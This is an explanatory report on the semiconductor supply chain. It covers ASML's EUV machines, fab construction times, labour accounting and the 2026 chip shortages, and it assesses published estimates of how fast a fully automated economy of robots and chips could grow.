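An EUV lithography machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin, turning them into a hot plasma that gives off extreme ultraviolet light. Mirrors guide the light to the mask and focus the pattern onto the wafer. The process runs in a vacuum because air absorbs the light. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, and its current standard model can print 230 wafers an hour.

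ASML designs and assembles these machines, but about 80% of its bill of materials comes from outside suppliers, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025. About 900 companies supply parts and modules. Two of them are German: Trumpf builds the laser, and Carl Zeiss SMT is the only supplier of mirrors and other optics. ASML states that Zeiss's capacity limits how many lithography machines ASML can produce. A chipmaker with money, land and trained staff could therefore still have to wait for Zeiss, two steps up the supply chain, to make the mirrors.

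ASML's staff assemble and test the machines in cleanrooms in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. The company shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025, fewer than one a week. A robot in a car factory can repeat the same weld hundreds of times in a shift, so it is worth designing the robot and the car around that weld. Because ASML makes so few machines, a special robot for each assembly step would be idle most of the time. Automating the assembly would probably require general-purpose robots that can learn a task from a few examples, similar to the robots that fabs need for repairs.

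The finished machine is too large to ship in one piece. ASML used to send its machines by air and now sends some by sea, which it says brings new risks of delay and damage. To deliver faster, it sometimes leaves part of the final testing until the machine is in the customer's fab. Technicians there reassemble the modules, connect them to power, gases and cooling water, align the optics and show that the machine meets its specifications.

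ASML's machines need human servicing for as long as they run. The company has about 10,000 customer support employees, nearly a quarter of its workforce, and its customers want their machines to run day and night. About 95% of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. Service work therefore depends on how many machines are in use, while assembly work depends on how many ASML sells each year. If robots took over the assembly but not the servicing, ASML would still need more technicians every year.

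Based on ASML's accounts, one EUV machine takes roughly 320 person-years of work by the company's staff, including researchers, managers and sales staff. This estimate divides staff time in proportion to sales. In 2025 ASML had about 44,000 employees and sales of €32.7 billion, or 1.35 employees per €1 million of sales. In the third quarter of 2026 it earned €4.1 billion from 17 EUV machines, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). The estimate excludes work by Zeiss, Trumpf and other suppliers.

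Even so, production is growing quickly. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML plans to make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and to expand its capacity by 30% in 2027. Another 30% increase in 2028 would let it make about 110 that year, two and a half times as many as in 2025. A model planned for early 2027 will also print up to 260 wafers an hour instead of 230. If every machine shipped in 2027 were the new model, ASML would ship 30% more machines, each 13% faster, and their total printing capacity would be 47% higher than that of the machines shipped in 2026.

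The fab engineer quoted earlier expected leading-edge chip capacity to grow by about 14% a year without advanced AI. ASML's plans suggest that lithography could support faster growth. But ASML may not meet those plans, and the supply of other fab tools would have to grow as quickly.

ASML reports that engineers with the expertise it needs are scarce and usually can't be hired from other industries, so it trains them itself. It says the job takes longer to learn as the machines become more complex, and that its suppliers have the same difficulty. More than half of its employees have been with the company for less than five years, so it can train people in large numbers. But if AI could do the same work, copying the software would be far faster than training tens of thousands of people over several years.

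### Other tools, materials and power

Lithography machines are a small minority of the tools in a fab. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make much of the equipment that deposits and etches films, and the American company KLA specialises in inspection. For older kinds of lithography, ASML competes with Canon and Nikon. These other tools are simpler than an EUV machine and are available from more than one supplier, but technicians still assemble, install and repair them.

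The wafers come mainly from a few companies, led by Shin-Etsu and SUMCO in Japan. Growing a silicon crystal is slow, and a furnace can control most of the process automatically. People load the furnace, move and inspect the crystals, and maintain the saws and polishing machines. Like a fab, a new wafer plant needs clean buildings and specialised equipment, though on a smaller scale, so it takes more than a few months to open one.

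Industrial gases are probably closer to full automation than anything else fabs buy. Companies such as Linde and Air Liquide separate nitrogen and oxygen from air in plants that run continuously with few operators. Photoresists and other speciality chemicals take more human work, because chemists have to develop them and check each batch for tiny impurities. Before switching to a new supplier, a chipmaker also has to process test wafers, which can take months, even if the chemical formula is the same.

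Mines further up the chain vary widely in how much human work they use. Some large iron ore mines in Australia already use driverless trucks. Chips also need tantalum, tin and tungsten, and *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026) links the mining of these metals to forced labour and child labour, particularly in the Democratic Republic of Congo and neighbouring countries. Where labour is that cheap, mine owners have little financial reason to buy robots, even if robots could do the work. Fabs need only small amounts of these metals, so a few mechanised mines might supply them. However, opening a new mine often takes more than a decade, much of it spent on exploration and permits.

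Governments can also cut off access to a material when enough of it exists. ASML says it, its suppliers and its customers are at risk from Chinese export controls on certain minerals. More robots would get around such controls only if they could mine and refine the same minerals elsewhere.

Power stations need few people to run them but many to build them and connect them to the grid. A chip boom increases demand for electricity because fabs and data centres both use a lot of it. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, warned in the company's annual report that electricity supply is not on course to grow fast enough if current trends in the energy use of leading AI models continue. More efficient equipment can help a little. Since 2018, ASML has cut the energy its EUV machines use each time they print a wafer by 57%, and it aims for another 30–40% over the next five to ten years.

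### How long it takes to build a fab

A large fab can have 40,000 square metres of cleanroom and 2,000 process tools, with an average of 50 connections per tool for power, gases, water, chemicals and waste. Semiconductor Digest takes these figures from a presentation by Exyte, a company that designs and builds chip factories. The stated total is over 50,000 connections, but 2,000 tools with 50 connections each would have 100,000. If each connection took two people one day, 100,000 connections would take about 900 person-years. The actual labour would vary by connection, since a pipe for a poisonous gas needs far more care than a power cable.

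The table compares two sets of building times. Exyte counts from permits and design until the fab can start processing wafers. The other set, which TrendForce reports, comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University that studied 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020. CSET counts from the start of construction to the start of production.

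| Place | Exyte: permits and design to first wafers | CSET: start of construction to production |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | – | 584 days (19 months) |
| South Korea | – | 620 days (20 months) |
| Taiwan | about 20 months, for one very large fab | 654 days (22 months) |
| United States | 38 months | 736 days (24 months) |
| Southeast Asia | – | 781 days (26 months) |
| Europe | 34 months | – |
| World average | – | 682 days (22 months) |

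Building a fab takes 18 months longer in the United States than in Taiwan by Exyte's figures, but less than three months longer by CSET's. The gap is smaller in CSET's data partly because CSET leaves out the time spent on permits before construction begins. Its average also goes back to 1990 and may hide a more recent slowdown. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the long American building times to permits and to the lack of round-the-clock construction.

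The equipment is much the same in both countries, so it can't explain why one takes almost twice as long. If a company can build a fab in Taiwan in 20 months, the extra 18 months in the other country aren't physically necessary. Robots that worked at night could save some of that time, but construction would still have to wait for permits. CSET's *No Permits No Fabs* recommends faster permits and notes that fabs also need essential suppliers nearby.

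Contractors' experience probably matters too. SemiAnalysis' *TSMC overseas fabs a success* reports that more than 90% of TSMC's capacity and 87% of its employees are in Taiwan, so contractors there have built one advanced fab after another. TSMC's first fab in Arizona fell a year behind schedule. Semiconductor Digest reports that construction costs about twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan. If construction is 10–15% of a fab's lifetime cost, doubling it makes the chips about 10–15% more expensive, which is a smaller obstacle than the delay.

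Construction robots can already drill ceilings, tie reinforcing bars and survey building sites. Each robot typically does one job, and workers have to set it up and do the surrounding work. Building sites change every day, which makes them difficult for robots. Builders can avoid part of this problem by assembling sections of pipework in a factory, where more regular conditions make the work easier to automate, and then installing each section whole. Workers still have to join the sections on site.

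### Counting everyone who helps to make a chip

TSMC spends about a tenth of its revenue on its own staff, but that excludes the labour used by its suppliers. Economists can calculate the total labour cost with input-output tables, which Wassily Leontief introduced in 1936. Statistics agencies such as Eurostat and the US Bureau of Economic Analysis publish these tables, according to *Decision support system for distributed manufacturing based on input-output analysis* (2022).

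Each row of the table shows where one industry's output goes. If Zᵢⱼ is what industry j buys from industry i, and Fᵢ is what industry i sells to final buyers such as households, then industry i's total output is

Xᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ + Fᵢ

Dividing each purchase by the buyer's output gives aᵢⱼ = Zᵢⱼ/Xⱼ, the amount of industry i's product behind each dollar of industry j's output. If industry j directly employs lⱼ workers per dollar of output, its total labour content tⱼ is

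tⱼ = lⱼ + Σᵢ tᵢaᵢⱼ

These are the equations from the chips-and-machines example, with dollars in place of physical units.

A simplified table with three industries shows how the calculation works for chips. TSMC, a chipmaker, employs about 0.73 people per $1 million of revenue, and ASML, an equipment maker, employs about 1.2. The remaining numbers are invented for illustration. For every $1 million of chips, the chipmaker uses up $200,000 of equipment and $150,000 of other goods and services. For every $1 million of sales, equipment makers buy $400,000 of other goods and services. For every $1 million of output, all other industries employ four people and buy $400,000 of goods and services from one another.

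| Where people work | Workers per $1 million of chips | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | 0.73 | 29% |
| Equipment makers | 0.24 | 10% |
| All other industries | 1.53 | 61% |
| Total | 2.50 | 100% |

In this example, a chipmaker that replaced its whole staff with machines would remove only 29% of the human work in a chip. Automating the equipment makers as well would raise this to 39%. The rest is in metalworking, transport, construction, electricity and other ordinary industries, which employ more people per dollar of output. If these industries employed two people per $1 million of output instead of four, the chipmaker's share of the work would rise to 42%, still less than half.

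A real estimate would have to correct for how official tables treat machinery. When a fab buys an etching machine, statisticians usually record it as an investment, which counts as a final sale rather than an input to chips. A standard calculation would therefore leave out most of the work that goes into chip equipment. Researchers can correct this by spreading the cost of each machine over its working life and treating each year's share as an ordinary purchase. They also need tables that cover several countries, because a chip from Taiwan contains work done in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. Many published tables group chips with other electronics, which can have a very different mix of labour and machinery.

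*The Anatomy of Value Creation* (2025) applies input-output methods to mobile phones made in India. For the financial year 2019–20, it estimates that phone production added $7.4 billion of value within India, 45% of it indirectly, through other industries. The year before, the indirect share was only 7%. The phone industry was growing fast, but such a large jump in one year suggests that the estimate is also very sensitive to the data. An estimate for chips could be just as unstable if it relied on a single year.

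Total labour content measures how far a good is from full automation, but it is a poor guide to which workers are holding back production today. Truck drivers might contribute far more hours to a chip than Zeiss's optics specialists. In a shortage, higher pay could attract more drivers within months, whereas a new optics specialist may need years of training. The few workers who can't be replaced quickly limit supply first, and the many others would start to matter once production had grown a great deal.

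### Why chips were scarce in 2026

The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026) describes a capacity shortage in TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which most new AI chips use. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected TSMC to need at least two more years to fully meet demand, because it first had to build and equip new cleanrooms.

AI chips are taking manufacturing capacity from phone chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI uses just under 60% of 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and will use 86% in 2027. That shift would give AI at least 43% more wafers even if TSMC added no capacity. It can't be repeated, because taking all the remaining wafers from phones and other products would then add only 16%. Some of the recent growth in AI compute has come from this kind of switching, so the growth rate overstates how fast the industry can build new capacity.

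Memory is scarce as well. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which SK hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make by stacking memory chips. According to SemiAnalysis, HBM takes up about three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of standard memory, and the next generation could take nearly four times as much. If a company with 100 wafers moved 20 of them from standard memory to HBM, its total memory output would fall by about 13%, because those 20 wafers would produce only as much memory as 6.7 did before.

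The processor and its memory then have to go into one package, which TSMC does with a technology called CoWoS. Clubic's *TSMC lance une course contre la montre* reports that TSMC could package about 35,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 75,000–80,000 a year later, with a target of 130,000 for the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates of just over 106,000 for 2026 and a target of 227,000 for 2027. The 2026 figures may differ because Clubic's is a target for the end of the year. Capacity more than doubled in 2025 but still fell short of demand. According to Clubic, Google had to cut its planned 2026 production of TPUs from four million to three million because it couldn't get enough packaging.

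A country can have an advanced fab and still be unable to finish AI chips. Chips from TSMC's fab in Arizona, for example, have to go to Taiwan for packaging because the company's two American packaging plants aren't due to start production until 2030.

Testing adds to the delay. Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and the next generation, Rubin, could take up to seven times as long. If each testing machine handles a quarter as many chips, the company needs four times as many machines to test the same number. Testing time per unit of compute grows more slowly, because each new chip also does more calculations. According to the study of chip assembly and testing mentioned at the start, full automation of this work is within reach, so packaging and testing may depend more on machines than on people.

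Those machines are also taking longer to arrive. Tom's Hardware reports that delivery times for chip equipment have risen from between three and six months to as much as eight. By July, TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had originally estimated. ASML expects demand for its lithography machines to exceed what it can make in both 2027 and 2028, and some customers have asked about orders for 2030. Most of the four-year wait for a 2030 order is time in a queue rather than time spent building the machine, and the queue would shorten if production caught up or demand fell.

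### Which limits would robots remove?

Past investment decisions caused part of the shortage. The AI boom began in late 2022, but The Decoder reports that TSMC's investment didn't exceed its previous peak until 2025. Memory makers added only moderate capacity after a severe slump in 2023. Fouquet admits that ASML at first expected AI to increase demand from only some of its customers. These companies were cautious because an idle fab loses enormous amounts of money. Even if robots had built the fabs, the owners would have had to order the fabs two or three years before they knew how many chips they could sell. Robots could reduce this problem by building faster, so owners wouldn't have to predict demand so far ahead.

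Permits and export controls are also human decisions, which governments could change without new technology. By contrast, AI that guides less experienced technicians through repairs might ease a shortage of skilled workers well before robots could do the repairs themselves. ASML already expects AI to help its support staff diagnose faults.

Other delays would remain even with unlimited skilled labour. Wafers would still spend months in the fab, concrete would need time to harden, and cleanrooms would need time to become clean. Zeiss could polish only as many mirrors as its equipment allowed. Robots could build more polishing equipment, but that equipment would need its own parts, and the delays would add up along the chain. Some delays could overlap. For example, a company could order lithography machines while still building the fab, if it was confident that both would be ready at about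 the same time.

The table at the end of this section rates each link. Human dependence is high if people do most of the essential physical work, medium if machines do the routine work and people handle faults and changes, and low if a few operators can run the whole process. Lead time is the time needed to add substantial capacity, and is short if under one year, medium if one to three years, and long if more than three. All the ratings are judgements. Those for wafers, gases, chemicals, electricity and transport are the least certain, because they are based on how such industries usually work and not on employment figures.

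| Link | Human dependence | Lead time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | high | medium | about 320 years of work by ASML's staff per machine; planned growth of 30% a year |
| EUV optics | high | medium to long | a single supplier, Zeiss, limits ASML's output; specialists take years to train |
| Other fab tools | high | short to medium | technicians assemble and install them; delivery takes up to eight months |
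| Wafers | medium | medium | furnaces largely control themselves; new plants need clean buildings and special equipment |
| Industrial gases | low | medium | continuous plants with few operators |
| Speciality chemicals | medium | medium | chemists check batches; chipmakers must test new suppliers' products on wafers |
| Memory | medium | medium | made in automated fabs that still need people for repairs; more output requires new cleanrooms |
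| Packaging and testing | medium | short to medium | TSMC's capacity more than doubled in 2025; its plants in Arizona are due in 2030 |
| Fab construction | high | medium to long | 19–26 months from the start of construction; 38 months with permits in the United States |
| Electricity | low to run, high to build | medium to long | few operators, but large construction projects and grid connections |
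| Mining | low to high | long | driverless trucks in some mines, forced and child labour in others; new mines often take over a decade |
| Transport | medium | short | people still fly the planes, crew the ships and handle the cargo; ASML can switch between air and sea |

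## How fast a closed loop could grow

AI and chips already form a feedback loop, although no company can yet make chips without people. AI companies sell access to their systems, spend the money on chips and use the chips to build better systems, which bring in more money. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this an economic feedback loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and consider it self-evident that the loop already operates inside AI companies.

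### Today's loop runs on money

The loop's strength depends on how much a company's budget grows when its AI improves, and how much its AI improves when it has more compute. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI raises the budget by 0.5%, and 1% more compute makes the AI 1.5% better. A 1% improvement then leads to another of 0.75%, and each round is smaller than the last. If the product of the two numbers were above 1, growth in AI could accelerate without better algorithms.

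Nobody has a good estimate of the first number. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment funds most of the companies' spending. Investors pay for chips now because they expect revenue later. A company that earns $10 billion and spends $25 billion on chips would have to cut its orders by 60% if investors lost confidence, even if its AI worked as well as before.

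The supply of chips has kept up so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total AI chip capacity grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year, the doubling every seven months mentioned earlier. At that rate, capacity would be almost 400 times larger after five years. They warn that shortages of power or capital, or slow growth in the wider economy, could limit this growth.

AI progress still depends on those extra chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, with compute held constant, progress would accelerate by itself only if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual productivity increase per point since coding agents appeared is 9%, though they think the figure is rising.

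### A small sector can borrow from a large economy

AI can grow this fast because it is still small compared with the industries that supply it. A company that wants to double its data centres can hire electricians from other building projects, outbid other buyers of copper and connect to the existing grid.

According to Epoch AI, AI uses only a few percent of US electricity, but the power that data centres need has roughly doubled every year. If AI used 3% of a fixed supply today and doubled its use every year, it would use 48% after four years and 96% after five. Well before then, data centres could grow only as fast as companies built new power stations.

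A closed loop has to make its own power stations, trucks and lathes. If it doubles its chips without doubling these other goods, it soon runs short of some of them. AI compute today can draw on a larger economy for such goods, so its growth is poor evidence of how fast a closed loop could grow.

### Calculating the limit from real industries

The most detailed estimate comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a four-part series published online in 2026. Its author, djbinder, researches biosecurity at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving. The series calculates von Neumann's maximum growth rate from American input-output tables for 2017, which divide the economy into 398 industries.

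With a single industry, the calculation fits on one line:

growth rate = (1 − a − d) / b

For each dollar of yearly output, a is the value of the goods used up, d is the cost of replacing worn-out capital, and b is the value of the buildings and machines required. If a is $0.50, d is $0.10 and b is $0.80, the industry has $0.40 of each dollar left for new capital. That is half of the $0.80 it already has, so it can grow by 50% a year. With 398 industries, a, d and b become tables, and a computer finds the mix of industries that lets them all grow together at the highest rate.

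The author then adds two industries, robots and compute, to replace all human labour. A robot body costs $30,000 and runs almost continuously, so it does the work of about four people. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and does the thinking of about 130 workers. The 130-worker figure depends on an estimate by Carlsmith (2020) of how much computation it takes to match a human brain, and the top of his plausible range is 10,000 times the bottom.

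The main calculation assumes that factories run day and night, as in a wartime mobilisation, and stop only for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. The next table shows the effect of adding more realistic assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and compute replace workers at a cost | 0.79 | 11 months |
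| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much capital | 0.70 | 12 months |
| New equipment takes 1 month to start working, and buildings take 6 | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Owners consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

These are continuous rates, so new machines start producing more machines before the year ends. An economy with a rate of 0.85 grows by about 134% in a year, not 85%. The doubling time in years is 0.693 divided by the rate.

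Paying for robots and compute lowers the growth rate only slightly, from 0.85 to 0.79. If they cost ten times as much, the rate would fall to 0.46, and the economy would double every 18 months. The growth rate therefore depends much less on the cost of robots than on whether they can do all the work.

All the growth rates are for an economy in which machines already do every job needed to produce the goods that matter for growth, so they are not evidence that such an economy is near. The author accepts that economists who forecast slow growth may be right if they expect that full automation won't happen.

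An almost closed economy would not grow at these rates for long either. If people still had to do 1% of the work, output could rise at most a hundredfold under the 1/(1 − X) rule. At 14 months per doubling, the economy would reach that ceiling in about eight years. A hundredfold increase would still be enormous, but most of today's chip supply chain is nowhere near 99% automated.

### Payback times

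Part 4 of the series, on energy, calculates each sector's payback time, which is how long the sector takes to produce as much of its product as was used to build it. For electricity, this is the total electricity needed to build a power station, make its steel, mine the ore for the steel and so on, divided by the station's yearly output. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the following results for today's energy supply and for an economy that runs entirely on electricity from solar panels.

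| Sector | Payback in years, today's energy | Payback in years, solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0.028 (10 days) | 0.028 |
| Iron and steel | 0.050 (18 days) | 0.053 |
| Machine tools | 0.079 (29 days) | 0.079 |
| Electric power | 0.082 (30 days) | 1.566 (19 months) |
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.111 (41 days) | 0.011 |
| **Maximum growth rate of the economy** | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |
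| **Doubling time of the economy** | 7 months | 17 months |

The growth rate of 1.15 is higher than the rates in Part 1 because the author excludes offices, company cafeterias and other things only human workers need. The 1.15 rate also ignores construction delays. If these delays are included, but are as short as the author thinks AI could make them, the rate is about 0.88 and the economy doubles in nine to ten months.

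Compute's payback time of ten days means that building a data centre, including all the work behind its chips and machinery, uses about as much calculation as a data centre supplies in ten days. It doesn't mean that the chip industry could build a second data centre in that time. The figure is so low because the author assumes that one server can direct the work of more than a hundred people. It excludes the steel, power and buildings that a data centre needs, though these do count towards the growth rate of the whole economy.

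So a short payback time means only that a sector's need for its own product won't hold back its growth. A payback time of 0.028 years would allow a growth rate of up to about 36 per year, and even oil and gas would allow 9, but the rate for the whole economy is only 1.15. In the chips-and-machines example, the machines needed for each chip likewise held back growth.

With solar power, energy is the clearest limit on growth. Solar panels take 1.566 years to produce the energy used, directly and indirectly, to expand them, so the economy can't grow faster than 1/1.566, or 0.64 a year. The actual maximum of 0.48 is not far below that. Energy matters less with fossil fuels. Making all energy free would raise the maximum from 1.15 to about 1.5, and then machine tools, steel and other capital goods would limit growth.

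Fossil fuels can't support the faster rate for long, though. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that making enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Coal would last longer but would do catastrophic damage to the climate. The 17-month doubling time is therefore the better guide to sustained growth with present technology.

The stock of AI compute already doubles every seven months, as fast as the closed economy could double with fossil fuels and much faster than it could with solar power. But part of today's growth comes from better chips, whereas the closed economy has fixed technology. If a dollar buys twice as much calculation every two years, spending on chips has to grow about 2.3-fold a year, doubling in about ten months, to produce the 3.3-fold annual growth in compute. Closing the loop would therefore not necessarily make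 chips multiply faster than they do now, but it could let growth continue after AI had become too large to expand by drawing resources from other industries.

### Solar panels that last a year

Manufacturers build solar panels to last about 25 years. In an economy that doubled every few months, a batch of panels would supply only a tiny fraction of total power for most of its life, so durability would be worth little. *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes a panel designed to last one year, a thin plastic film that robots roll out over the ground and fasten with steel staples.

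A system of such panels with iron-based batteries and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line would take about ten days to produce the energy needed to make it. The factories that make the panels, cables and batteries also take energy to build, and the materials take time to process. Counting both, the author finds the power supply could double in about 16 days. Other versions, with shorter lines or no batteries, take between 9 and 23 days.

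Nobody has built this system, which the author designed with help from the AI system Claude. It uses perovskite tandem solar cells, which manufacturers don't yet make on a large scale. At about 100 terawatts, more than five times the world's current power use, it would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium, although seawater contains more iodine and other designs might not need caesium. The calculation shows that physics allows energy production to grow much faster than it can with today's panels. It is weaker evidence that engineers could achieve a doubling time of 16 days, because the design depends on dozens of estimates that no factory has tested.

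If energy stopped limiting growth, chips might limit it instead. The author expects mining and smelting to keep up, but cautions that vehicles, robots and chips have much longer supply chains and need more advanced manufacturing. They would plausibly be a tighter limit than energy, and how fast their production could grow is harder to work out from physics.

### What the tables miss about chips

Chips are a small part of the fastest-growing economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Data centres produce 0.5% of its output and robot factories 1.4%. Construction rises from 4.7% of output today to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Most of the effort in this economy would go into making buildings, metals and machines, with only as much going into compute as was needed to run them.

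Compute's ten-day payback time depends on the estimate of the brain's computing needs. If replacing a worker took 100 times as much calculation, the top of Carlsmith's range, and the payback time rose in proportion, it would be 2.8 years. Compute would be a tighter limit than solar power, and the economy would take at least 23 months to double. AI companies are quickly reducing the calculation needed for a given task, so the extra delay might not last, but the ten-day figure is far less certain than it appears in the table.

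Input-output tables also describe averages, grouping the most advanced AI chips with much simpler ones, which older equipment can make. The author treats the United States as a closed economy, so a lithography machine from the Netherlands counts as if an American machinery maker had produced it in the usual way. A shortage of mirrors from Zeiss would appear in the tables as a higher price, if at all.

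One figure in Part 4 suggests that chip factories are unusually demanding to build. The author calculates that today's semiconductor plants have to run for 235 days before the energy in the materials they have processed equals the energy that went into building them, compared with 38 days for aluminium smelters. A fast-growing economy would always have to devote more of its output to building new chip factories than smelters of the same throughput.

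A reader of the series thought the supply of leading-edge chips was likely to be the main bottleneck, and doubling it every year with current technology would be difficult. The author replied that chips are a small fraction of the capital needed, and that a larger chip industry could make up for long delivery times. But the author hadn't studied the question in detail and admitted that the tables might hide such a bottleneck inside a broader industry.

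The reply holds for a chip industry that is already large enough. If fabs take two years to build and output has to double every year, the industry needs four times today's capacity in two years, so it must have three fabs under construction for each one in operation. That is expensive but possible if suppliers can equip them all. Reaching that scale is the hard part. ASML plans to increase its production capacity by about 30% a year, and at that rate doubling it would take more than two and a half years.

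Delays also make technical improvements less valuable. Suppose an economy could grow at 1.15 a year if new capital started working immediately. If there is an average delay of L years, only the output of L years ago is now in use as new capital, and the growth rate g has to satisfy

g = 1.15 × e^(−gL)

where e is about 2.718. The table shows the resulting doubling times, along with those for an economy whose machines produce twice as much.

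| Average delay | Doubling time | Doubling time with machines twice as productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| 1 year | 13 months | 9 months |
| 2 years | 18 months | 13 months |

Doubling the machines' output halves the doubling time if there is no delay, but reduces it by only about a quarter if the delay is two years. The average delay is roughly half the construction time, because builders use up materials gradually. A fab that takes two years to build would therefore have a delay of about a year, plus the time its owner needs to reach a good yield.

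Part 3 uses more detailed delays for each industry, and those for chips look optimistic. It assumes that AI would eliminate permitting time and that fabs would process an advanced wafer in a third of the roughly 90 days they now take. No fab has yet shown that it can process leading-edge wafers in a month.

### The first doubling takes longest

The maximum growth rate applies only after the economy has the right mix of industries, and the American economy is far from that mix. It has plenty of houses, shops and offices but makes relatively little machinery and metal. Part 2 of the series calculates how long the change would take if robots could do every job from the first day. It assumes that households keep their current standard of living and that a planner invests everything else in whichever industries allow the fastest growth.

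The machinery and metals sectors double within months because they are so small today that moving a modest amount of investment into them is enough. Electricity and other utilities take the longest to double because they are already large and need a lot of capital to expand. Since everything uses energy, the author treats utilities as the best measure of the economy's size.

| Size of utilities | Years needed at today's factory hours | Years needed at emergency rates |
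|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

At emergency rates, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. The doublings get shorter because the economy's mix of industries improves, which moves growth towards a steady rate. Someone who saw only the first three years might wrongly conclude that full automation had been a disappointment, or that growth was accelerating explosively.

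With an average construction delay of half a year and at most half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. Demolishing unneeded buildings and reusing their parts saves no more than a few months, because most existing buildings are still in use and houses contain little that is useful for making machines such as lathes.

The transition doesn't need the whole country to take part. In a simpler version of the model, investors put a share of the economy's output into a separate automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. If they put in 13%, roughly what the United States now invests in structures and equipment, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in 0.1%, it takes about twelve. Investing 130 times less delays the doubling by only about seven years because the automated sector soon gets most of its capital by reinvesting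 its own output.

A small group of investors could therefore start such a loop, provided it was closed. A sector that still needed outside chips would do well at first, because its orders would be tiny compared with the world's supply. It would run short of chips only after several doublings.

### Faster ways to make the same goods

Companies chose today's production methods when labour was expensive and capital grew slowly. In Part 3, the author asks how much faster an automated economy could grow using existing or past methods, and estimates a maximum growth rate of between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

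The most certain gain comes from leaving out what only people need, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. Better management could also help. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant that outperforms 90% of the others makes about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, though the author expects AI to close only about a third of that gap.

Cheaper, less durable machines might help more. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow a billionfold during the life of a machine built to last 30 years, so the machine's later output would hardly matter. Building three machines that each last a few years could be a better use of the same steel. The author's limits on how far engineers could take this are Claude's guesses, not based on measurements.

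Older factories are also better suited to fast growth. Since 1947, American industry has replaced workers with machinery, which made each worker more productive but increased the capital needed per unit of output. As a result, the maximum growth rate calculated from the tables has fallen by more than half. In an economy with abundant robots, a 1947 steel mill that employed 50 people could be a better choice than a modern mill with five people and much more equipment. Allowing the calculation to use any mix of methods from 1947 to 2017 for 97 different goods, and adding most of the other changes, brings the doubling time below five months.

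None of this helps much with chips. There is no 1947 method for making an AI chip, so the author takes the methods for robots and compute from the 2017 tables. A leading-edge fab also can't save much by using flimsier equipment, since a lithography machine has to position wafers with extreme precision for as long as it runs. Faster methods elsewhere would make chips more likely to be the slowest part of the loop.

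### Why robots may multiply more slowly than AI improves

*The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note that Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar published in May 2025, reaches similar speeds with a simpler method. They expect three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers through phones and other devices, which could increase physical output about tenfold within a few years. In the second, robot factories build more robot factories and double about once a year. In the third, machines on the scale of molecules copy themselves in days or weeks.

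The tenfold gain is the product of three guesses. Good instructions might make workers twice as productive, better management might make companies three times as productive, and people leaving office jobs for physical work might double the number of physical workers. Multiplying these gives 12, which is rounded down to 10. The calculation assumes that the gains don't overlap, although good instructions for workers are part of what makes a company well run. It is also of little use for fabs, where yield and equipment often limit output more than the number of workers does.

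For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar compare American manufacturers' annual output with the value of their buildings and equipment. The output is about half that value, so the buildings and equipment would take about two years to produce their own value. They expect better management by AI to reduce this to a year or less.

Their other method estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do work worth $240,000 a year, so if it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, which is spread over many robots. If robots doubled every few months, their owners would have to keep building new factories, and including that cost raises the estimate to between one and two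 years. The estimate then falls to about a year because AI would also replace the people who now help to make robots.

They expect AI to improve faster than robots multiply, partly because AI technology advances faster. AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less and chips in about two years, while robots may take one to four years. A more important reason is that AI can be copied faster. A company that has trained a better AI system can run millions of copies on its existing chips straight away, but a company that has designed a perfect robot needs years to produce millions of them. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

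Robots will probably also start later than AI that does office work. Office work leaves documents and other records that AI can learn from, while data on physical work is expensive to collect. So the people who repair lithography machines and etching tools could remain essential for years after AI takes over the chip designers' work.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up once robots start to multiply. Experience in other industries suggests that the number of robots would double one to five times before costs halved, which would double the growth rate. If costs halved after three doublings, and each of those took a year, robots would then be doubling every six months. They note that some other part of the system, such as factories or infrastructure, might improve more slowly and limit how fast the number of robots grows.

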